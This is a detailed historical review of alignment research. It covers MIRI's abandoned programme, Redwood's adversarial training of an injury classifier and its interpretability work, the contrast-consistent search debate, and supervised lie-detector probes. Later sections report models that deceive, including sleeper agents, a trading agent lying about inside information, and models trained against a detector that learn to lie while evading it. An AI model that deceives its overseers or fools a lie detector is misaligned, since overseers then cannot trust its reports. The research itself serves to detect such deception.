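MIRI described its 2018 progress as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, and partly blamed the usual difficulties of software development. In its December 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) said its research team had doubled in two years and would soon number 20. It planned to add about ten more people by the end of 2021. Soares reported "steady progress" and expected exciting results reasonably soon, but was disappointed not to have them already.

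A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought they had to finish before AI with general human abilities arrived, and the work was going too slowly, so they preferred to look for something with a better chance. As far as the public account shows, no particular experiment had gone wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected.

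Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Outsiders could not settle the question because MIRI had kept the work private. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, could describe the argument that defeated their debate protocol, so other people could try to design a protocol that it would not defeat.

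MIRI partly credited a change in working conditions for its decision to abandon the 2017 programme. When the pandemic began, many of its researchers moved to houses in fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked together. They found that they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most and changed direction more often. Abandoning the programme was the largest of these changes in direction.

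Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of it and others began different experiments. The agent foundations team carried on. MIRI's leaders had no obvious programme to move everyone to, because they were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment methods popular elsewhere. They spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up their views.

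### From research to policy

In January 2024, MIRI announced the strategy it had adopted during 2023. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication with the public came second, in support of the first, and research third. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) linked the new strategy to Malo Bourgon's move from chief operating officer to chief executive.

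MIRI made the decision because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful about politics. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AI with general human abilities would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. The release of ChatGPT had got policymakers talking about the risk of extinction, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's site for a week. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

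This reversed one of the main arguments of the 2018 post. Soares had written that MIRI's strength was research rather than outreach, which plenty of other people were already doing. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, made a similar argument against the new strategy in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a policy push could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term and wanted more of it, including experiments that could support safety standards.

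In June 2024, about six months after the announcement, MIRI said that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. When a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time for research would not at least sponsor the researchers, a MIRI staff member answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this line of work, though he thought it did more good than harm.

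Abram Demski, a researcher on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a page where people could pay for his work directly. A member of MIRI's communications team later said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

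### Redwood's injury classifier

Some people from MIRI joined Redwood Research. Buck Shlegeris, who had handled enquiries about MIRI's recruitment workshops, became one of Redwood's leaders, and Seraphina Nix, whom MIRI hired in 2019, worked on Redwood's first large project. Redwood experimented on existing language models, so it could measure whether a method was working.

The project tested adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail and developers then train the system on those inputs. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues investigated whether this could make failures extremely rare, which matters where a single mistake by an AI system could be catastrophic. As a proxy task, they tried to stop a language model that continued pieces of fan fiction from ever describing an injury. An injury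 is easy for a reader to recognise but hard to define in a formula, and the researchers expected the same to be true of real catastrophes.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a story continuation described someone getting hurt, rather than retraining the model that wrote the stories. A filter rejected any continuation whose estimate was above a threshold, and the story model generated another. A very low threshold also rejects many harmless continuations, but the researchers found that they could set it low without making the accepted text noticeably worse.

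Even before adversarial training, this filter reduced the share of continuations of ordinary text that described an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. Finding such rare failures by reading random samples is slow and expensive, so the researchers paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, and gave them a tool that suggested words to substitute. With the tool, a contractor found a failure in the original classifier every 13 minutes for about $8, around a thousandth of the cost of random sampling.

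The researchers added these failures to the training data, with the correct labels, and retrained the classifier. Contractors then needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a failure with the tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. The classifier had become harder to fool with the kind of attack it had trained on, but it was still far from never failing, since an attacker using the tool could expect to succeed within half an hour.

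Redwood Research published its own assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in September 2022. The team had aimed to build a classifier that, as far as it could tell, never let a description of injury through. It believed this would be the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding such a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. If the classifier succeeded, the team planned to remove parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. The project fell well short of its aim. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and the classifier still passed some flagrant descriptions of injury.

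Poor choices in Redwood's own training process could explain the result, so Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work. Its researchers had first guessed that the word-substitution tool made attacks about ten times faster, but when they compared contractors with and without it, the gain was closer to a factor of two for the mild failures the contractors were finding. Redwood also later decided that the tone of its first announcement was too positive for such weak results.

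The researchers knew of changes that might have helped, such as redefining the task and training the story model itself instead of a filter. But those changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the researchers expected to learn faster from simpler problems. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, later defended the classifier in a reply to a critic, saying it had seemed substantially more robust than the one comparable model he had tried, a Meta classifier that judged whether a text was positive or negative. That is a fair point about the engineering, but Redwood had aimed to eliminate failures, and being more robust than Meta's model would not have achieved that.

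### Redwood leaves interpretability

Redwood's researchers also worked on interpretability. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt give the fullest account of why they stopped in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025. Greenblatt came to Redwood to write material for MLAB, a training course it ran, and to help teach it. He then worked without success on a theoretical version of adversarial training before moving to interpretability. One of the group's better-known projects traced how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Shlegeris thinks this helped the field, if only by showing that explanations can be less neat than researchers want.

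Redwood Research then developed causal scrubbing, a way to score an explanation of what a model does. Suppose someone claims that one part of a model registers only whether the previous noun is plural. If so, its activations on one sentence with a plural noun should be interchangeable with its activations on another. Researchers make many such swaps and measure how much of the model's performance remains. A large drop in performance means the part was doing something the explanation left out.

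In late 2022 they applied this test to explanations that people had proposed over the years. The scores were unimpressive, and Shlegeris recalls that this shook the team, because they had believed some of the explanations were good.

Greenblatt had meanwhile reached a similar view by trying to work out how models with two to four layers decide whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He chose the question because it accounts for a fairly large share of a model's errors, not because he expected a tidy answer. He found many small rules, corrections to those rules, and corrections to the corrections. The only obvious way to reproduce the result was to train another model. He concluded that researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to explain, and may mistake one real mechanism for the whole of the model's behaviour.

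Most of this work is unpublished, so other researchers can't check it as they can the injury classifier. Greenblatt also cautions that results from small models may not fully apply to large ones, though he suspects that larger models are mostly no easier to understand.

Shlegeris now says that Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically", and spent the time thinking about how AI was likely to develop and what a safety plan would require. Greenblatt is less sure what they should have done, but finds that conclusion reasonable. Both are judging in hindsight, after a later agenda went better. In the same conversation, Shlegeris also suggests that they could have continued with lower expectations, like biologists with the first microscope who simply look at things and report what they see. Both still favour some interpretability work, particularly on how models make decisions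 in pursuit of goals.

After a few other projects, Redwood began designing safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. This agenda grew out of the last 20 minutes of a meeting, when Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy asked what Redwood would do if it had to align AI systems immediately. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, then about two months.

### Explanations and money

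Redwood explained the end of its classifier project with numbers, examples of failures and a list of its own mistakes, so a reader who thought the researchers had given up too early could see what to try next. MIRI was candid about how little hope its leaders had left, but readers had to trust their judgement about work that nobody outside MIRI had seen. When the agent foundations team left, at least one reader asked for a post-mortem of its work. Another, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, asked for a list of recent outputs with their costs, and suggested that MIRI could describe even secret projects by type and hours worked.

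MIRI thought its research was too slow, and Redwood thought it could learn more elsewhere, but neither organisation had proved that its old method could not work. Both judgements depended on how the leaders saw the alternatives, which may be why MIRI took three years to settle on a new priority while Redwood went straight to other experiments.

MIRI could afford those three years. It had raised only $601,120 of the $1 million it sought in its 2019 campaign, according to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, but in 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others. With larger grants and smaller research ambitions, it did not need another formal fundraiser. The MIRI (2024) end-of-year update put annual spending from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, peaking in 2020, the year the programme failed. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million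 in reserves, enough for just over two years, but it didn't know how many of the donors who had backed its alignment research would also pay for policy work.

Redwood had about $20 million in funding, but Thomas pointed out that around a third of this was for running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers, which left roughly $13 million for everything else. He argued that most of Redwood's expected value came from the possibility that it would produce more research per dollar than it had so far. By one outside count in 2023, its research team had fallen from a peak of 15 people to 10 after several rounds of layoffs and other departures.

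## Finding a model's knowledge without labels, December 2022 to December 2023

MIRI and Redwood mostly judged their own programmes and explained afterwards why they had stopped, whereas contrast-consistent search (CCS) was criticised publicly. CCS is an unsupervised method that looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves like truth. Its inventors released the method and code in December 2022, and others spent the next year testing it, trying to improve it and arguing about it. By the end of 2023, a Google DeepMind team that had hoped to use CCS had concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't help.

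### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem behind CCS came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu that Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. Suppose that a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program uses its predictions to choose actions whose results will look good on camera. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, but nobody could detect it from the footage. ARC wanted a way to train the model to report such latent knowledge, meaning information that it uses internally but does not reveal in its output.

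Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that it reports what it knows, because people can reward only answers they can check. On those questions, a "direct reporter", which gives the model's own view of what is happening, earns the same reward as a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and answers with that. The two disagree only when the person is mistaken, and then nobody can supply the right label. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's, and later offered prizes for proposed solutions.

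Language models already have a mild form of this problem. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns common misconceptions, and a model that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters don't notice. Labels written by people contain the same mistakes. An unsupervised method appealed to Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly because it needs no such labels. It might also work on questions no person could answer.

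ARC was looking for a solution that would hold up in the worst case. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper from Berkeley and Peking University, instead treated the problem as one where experiments on existing models could make progress.

### How CCS works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes two statements, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One must be true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't have to say which.

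The language model then processes both statements, and the researcher records its activations. These differ in at least two ways within each pair, because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. The difference in wording could easily drown out the difference in truth. To remove it, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" statements, subtracts this average from each of them, and does the same separately for the "No" statements:

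φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. This step is called normalisation.

A linear probe turns each normalised list of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

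The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. Answering 0.5 to both statements gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Answering 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and answering 1 and 0 gives zero.

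To answer a new question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and reads a result above 0.5 as "yes". But a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right, because swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) changes neither term of the loss. Burns and colleagues therefore tried reading results above 0.5 as "yes" and as "no" for each probe, and reported the more accurate reading. They suggested a way to choose without labels, but their evaluation used the correct answers for this one choice.

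### Results against asking the model directly

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Their main baseline was "zero-shot" answering, in which the researcher prompts the model with the question and takes whichever of the two answers the model assigns the higher probability. Some models are biased towards one answer whatever the question, so a calibrated version of this baseline shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time.

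| Method | Average accuracy | Typical variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Asking directly, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS beat calibrated answers by four points on average and depended less on the wording of the prompt. It still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and on one model, RoBERTa, it did about two points worse than calibrated answers. The averages leave out one of the six models because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

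In the experiment closest to ARC's problem, Burns and colleagues tried to make models give false answers by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models gave much the same answers as before, so they couldn't be used to test whether CCS stays accurate when a model is prompted into giving false answers. Burns and colleagues also noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour. The fall in accuracy may therefore have come from the unfamiliar prompt and not from the model giving answers that contradicted its knowledge.

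There was better evidence that CCS had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, so it couldn't have relied on a quirk of the reviews. It was harder to tell whether that general property was the model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

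Burns argued that CCS might eventually isolate a model's knowledge. He expected even a very advanced model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, perhaps one for what people believe, one for what an aligned superhuman system would believe and one for what a misaligned system would believe. Someone could then examine them and pick out the right one. Much of the later criticism targeted this argument.

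### The warnings of the first year

The earliest objection, Huben's *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022), came in the same month as the method. Huben pointed out that language models are very good at role-play and might represent hundreds of worldviews, each as consistent as the model's own. Huben also noted that the tests compared CCS with the correct answers, which measures latent knowledge only if the model knows all of them. Huben had no new experiments and thought it too early to judge the first version of a method.

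In March 2023, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy, above the 50% one might expect, partly because of the rule that lets the researcher choose the better of two readings. CCS still did better. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% means making a fifth as many errors, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Still, comparing CCS with a 50% baseline had made it look more impressive than it was.

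Roger then tested whether the direction CCS found was unique. He trained 20 probes in sequence, restricting each to directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy declined only slightly. For the UnifiedQA model, with probes trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. This left at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs, and since mixtures of them often worked too, choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information. Burns agreed that the direction wasn't unique, but wanted to know whether the 20 probes classified statements as true or false in roughly the same way, in which case the choice between them would matter little.

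Roger's results on the loss itself were more awkward. A probe that ignores its input and answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of

(0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2

and on new examples the loss of a trained CCS probe was sometimes higher than that. The probe often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and still gave the right answer once the two numbers were averaged. So CCS could be accurate without satisfying the consistency conditions that were supposed to explain its accuracy. Roger nevertheless called the research direction interesting and promising, and recommended ways to get cleaner results from it.

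In May 2023, Scott Emmons drew a similar conclusion from figures that Burns and colleagues had published. They had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction along which data vary the most. PCA on the differences between paired activations reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS, even though PCA doesn't require probabilities to add up to one. Emmons argued that most of CCS's accuracy came from using pairs.

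Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a supervised probe on a model from Meta. The supervised probe classified statements of scientific fact with an accuracy of 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. When they gave it negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. The probe had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in the negated ones. CCS also sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, even though it trains on both a statement and its opposite. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that even if language models have beliefs, which they regarded as an open empirical question, consistency alone could not guarantee finding truth.

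Open Philanthropy helped fund both sides of this exchange. It supported Burns through a fellowship and, according to the journal version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, partly supported Levinstein.

### EleutherAI's attempt to improve CCS

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, based its own work on latent knowledge on CCS, according to its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In spring 2023, a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the method more reliable, because its results varied a good deal between runs, datasets and models.

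Their replacement, VINC-S, looks for a direction along which statements spread out widely, a statement and its negation move opposite ways, and paraphrases land in nearly the same place. Researchers can add labelled examples if they have them. A standard calculation finds the best direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point.

EleutherAI later described the experimental side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". The team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears. They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best version of VINC-S scored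 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple supervised method and 0.611 for an older unsupervised one. The best settings gave no weight to the rule about negations, on which CCS had been based, and across all layers that rule made the results worse.

### The proof at Google DeepMind

Farquhar and colleagues replaced the suspicion that many features could satisfy the CCS loss with a proof that any yes-or-no feature can. Their experiment with film reviews gives a convenient example. Each prompt contains a review, followed by the opinion of a character called Alice, who says at random that it is positive or negative. The statement x⁺ ends "I think it is positive" and x⁻ ends "I think it is negative". Imagine one probe that perfectly tracks what the review says and another that perfectly tracks Alice:

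| Review | Alice's opinion | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Alice probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the second row, the Alice probe is wrong about the review. Its loss there is

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

and the loss of the truth probe is

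[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

Both probes have the same loss on every row. The Alice probe is right about only half of the reviews, but its loss is perfect, so training does not favor the truth probe over it.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let h be any property of a question that takes the value 0 or 1, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero whatever h stands for.

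Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem about imperfect ones. If a probe answers 0.9 and 0.2, its reverse answers 0.1 and 0.8. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, so the first term of the loss is the same. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards closeness to 0 and ignores closeness to 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no good reason for this and corrected it, which gives both versions the same loss. Reversing a probe on selected questions can then make it give any set of answers without changing its loss.

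The theorems do not show that a linear probe can represent every such set of answers, or that training will find it. CCS might therefore still have found knowledge in practice if knowledge was easier to find than anything else.

### What the probes learned in practice

Farquhar and colleagues used two versions of Google's T5 model, one of them trained to follow instructions, and DeepMind's own 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

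The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" had shown that CCS could pick up a random word instead of the correct answer. PCA and a standard clustering method did the same, so the CCS loss was not the only cause. All three methods seemed to pick up whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. On a set of questions about the topics of short texts, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word, and PCA and clustering still found the correct answer.

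When the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied, the probes on Chinchilla predicted her view after she stated it only once. With the T5 model trained to follow instructions, she had to state it several times before the effect was clear.

In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the question. The examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts by topic. She classified them correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist and wanted to avoid the word. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but did well on everything else. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers, as did all the methods on the instruction-following T5. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with stated opinions, but the set-up is closer to what could happen by accident.

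Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test without inserted distractions. Using questions about common misconceptions, they compared a plain prompt with one with added instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. On Chinchilla, the probes were more accurate with the added instructions. If the probes had been detecting the model's knowledge, the instructions should not have mattered. A researcher who doesn't know the answers in advance has no principled way to choose between the prompts.

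One reader of the team's forum post didn't see how a linear probe could learn such features. Both statements in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only the word would give both the same probability and have a high loss. The reply was that the probe detects the combination of the added word and the statement's ending. Models seem to store such combinations as separate directions, which normalisation doesn't remove. The paper makes a related point about Alice, which is that the probe may only register whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt. If so, the result would not show how the model represents another person's beliefs.

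Farquhar and colleagues were pessimistic about future methods largely because they expect a powerful model to represent what many other agents know, possibly including other superhuman systems. They also expect it to store this in much the same way as its own knowledge, so any consistency rule that picks out the model's knowledge would also pick out the other agents'. They tested whether CCS would find the beliefs of such a simulated agent, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them were still 90% to 95% confident in the idea and one was 75% confident, though they admitted that they were less confident than before. The case against all similar methods therefore rests more on argument than the case against CCS, which is supported by a proof and several experiments.

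### The poll and the reasons behind it

Farquhar and colleagues published these doubts on 18 December 2023, in a post that accompanied the paper. They had been excited about CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it, by comparing a model's statements with the probe's readings of its knowledge. Five of the six authors were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with putting an alignment strategy into practice. They leaned towards the same view of the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency, but with only 70% confidence.

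These numbers record the opinions of five colleagues who had worked on the same experiments, so they aren't independent of one another. They are still unusually informative for a negative result, because they separate the method the team had tested from the ones it had not. The team also said what would change its mind:

- evidence from inside a model that it stores its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates
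- a loss with a strong argument for why it would single out the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

The last of these was a main point in their disagreement with Burns and his co-authors. A probe that matches the correct answers on a test may be detecting what the model knows, or what some well-informed character would say. The team thought nobody had shown which of the two CCS had found.

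The post probably also affected people outside DeepMind. A commenter who promoted it on the forum wrote that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in alignment, and that he knew of dozens who had wanted to start working in this direction within the past year or so.

### Dating the change

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First damaging result | March 2023: Roger's experiments with random and repeated probes |
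| Acceptance by the method's own users | 18 December 2023: the DeepMind team's post |
| Announced decision | The same post, in effect, though it doesn't formally end a project |
| Visible change in output | December 2023: new work by Burns and by EleutherAI |

The DeepMind post came nine months after Roger's experiments in March, but only three days after the DeepMind paper of 15 December. March is the better starting point for measuring the lag across the field as a whole, although Roger's findings left plenty of room for hope that CCS would work, and he did not present them as a reason to stop. The theorems removed any reason to expect the loss itself to single out knowledge, so anyone who still expected CCS to work had to explain why training would happen to favour knowledge over everything else.

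The visible changes came too early for the DeepMind paper to have caused them. Burns had moved to OpenAI, where he led work on "weak-to-strong generalisation" that was published in the same month. It tests whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's imperfect labels, so it goes back to using labels and measures how bad they can be. At OpenAI, Burns and his colleagues also tried rewarding consistency between paraphrases, and according to EleutherAI they found that it didn't help.

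Zachary Kenton, one of the five authors in the poll, later led the 2024 experiments on debate with weak judges at Google DeepMind. In a talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma suggested using interpretability to look for structural differences between a model's own knowledge and other features that pass the consistency test.

EleutherAI turned to building better tests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced the Alice and Bob models on which the group later measured VINC-S. The researchers had trained these models to give false answers in known circumstances, so they could check whether a probe still found the truth. In the middle layers, both supervised and unsupervised probes did well, even when the model's output was wrong. This showed that unsupervised probes could sometimes work as intended. It doesn't contradict the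 DeepMind results, since truth may have been prominent in these models.

Other researchers kept working on the original flaw. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that normalisation removes only the most obvious difference between paired statements, and that the next most obvious one may not be knowledge. It proposes a more thorough normalisation to remove distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed". A distraction that is itself a consistent set of beliefs is a harder problem, which Huben had raised in the month CCS came out.

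## The move to supervised truth probes and lie detectors, 2023 to 2026

Supervised truth probes avoid the flaw that undermined contrast-consistent search (CCS) because they are trained on the right answers. CCS training never used those answers, so a CCS probe could get a perfect score by tracking what Alice said about a film. A supervised probe that did this would misclassify half of the reviews and score badly. Researchers were already building supervised probes before CCS was refuted in December 2023. But these probes need examples that people can label with confidence, and researchers have struggled to find such examples of an AI system lying.

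### How to build a supervised probe

The researcher first collects statements and marks each one as true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The language model processes them, and the researcher records its activations, usually from a single layer. The probe is the linear classifier described earlier, which turns a list of activations into a probability p that the statement is true. Training looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible on average:

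L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 that a statement is true, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, when the statement is true and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, when it is false. A deception detector works the same way, but with responses labeled deceptive or honest.

The researcher also has to choose the score at which the detector flags a response. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector that reads the middle layer of a model at the end of its response. It caught about 68% of deceptive responses when they allowed it to flag 0.1% of truthful ones by mistake, and about 91% when they allowed 1%.

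Labels exist only where people already know the answer, which brings back the problem that ARC described in 2021. A probe can fit the labels by reading either the model's own view or what a well-informed person would believe, and training does not favour the first. Using a supervised probe on questions that nobody can answer therefore depends on it generalising from easier ones. This can fail even with simple facts. In Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 tests, a probe did worse than guessing on negated statements.

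### Work already under way in 2023

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes to study the layers of neural networks in 2016, long before the dispute over CCS. In April 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and its accuracy was above 80%, according to Cundy and Gleave. In October, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements. Also that year, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, in which they looked for patterns in activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and used them to read or change a model's behaviour.

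All this work came out before the DeepMind paper, so that paper can't have started the move to labeled data. The supervised probe in the 2022 CCS paper was already far more accurate than CCS, so people who wanted accuracy on questions with known answers had a better method from the beginning. The DeepMind paper mainly weakened the case for preferring CCS on questions without known answers, a problem supervised probes don't solve either.

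Some of the researchers involved later worked with probes, while others worked on different problems. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, and Fabien Roger, who had criticised CCS in March 2023, both worked on Anthropic's 2025 study of probe-based monitors that need little compute. Sebastian Farquhar and Vikrant Varma, who led the DeepMind paper, worked on a training method that discourages AI systems from exploiting flaws in their rewards.

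Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents worked on lie and deception detectors in 2025, and 20 to 40 on extracting latent knowledge. The two estimates can't be added together, because some papers appear under both. The work on latent knowledge still included a new software package for running CCS. The package's lead author, Walter Laurito, also helped build a set of tests for lie detectors.

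### From false statements to deceptive models

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones does not necessarily detect the more worrying behaviour of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested probes on models with backdoors, which their colleagues had trained to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The results, reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, were encouraging. But researchers had deliberately installed the bad behaviour, and a model might produce it as an automatic response to the trigger, without any aim to mislead.

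Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues came closer to the real concern in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025. In one scenario, the model plays a trading agent that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Cundy and Gleave report that these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

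Even these rates would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses a person or a more expensive system should examine, but its results would not justify acting on each alarm.

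Probes suit this kind of first check because they read activations the language model has already computed, which takes very little extra compute. The Anthropic study that Mikulik and Roger worked on proposed reusing a model's representations to reduce the compute needed for the company's harmful-content filters. In another 2025 paper, Alex McKenzie and colleagues used probes to pick out high-stakes conversations. The linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind also detected harmful requests. People can recognise a request for help with a weapon, so they can label as many examples as they need, but labelling a model's intention to deceive is much harder. Arb Research estimated the effort on safeguards in general, including filters and monitors that don't use probes, at more than 100 full-time equivalents, at least twice its highest estimate for lie detectors.

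### Training a model against its own lie detector

A company with a good lie detector would be tempted to use it in training to reward the model for honesty, but the model could learn to fool the detector instead. Cundy and Gleave tested this with about 65,000 examples, each containing a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's instructions mention that the app has recommended unsuitable material to children. The truthful answer admits this and the deceptive one denies it.

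They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and simulated the judgements of human raters on the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. The chance that a rater preferred a missed lie to the truth was

e² ÷ (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

so the model had a real incentive to lie if it could get away with it.

A rough calculation suggests that even a mediocre detector should remove this incentive. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie is worth on average

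2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. But this assumes that the model can't tell which lies will get through.

In the experiment, models trained with GRPO, a trial-and-error method, lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, and the detector almost never flagged the lies. One model lied 93% of the time with a detector that caught 57% of lies, but only 8% of the time with one that caught 95%.

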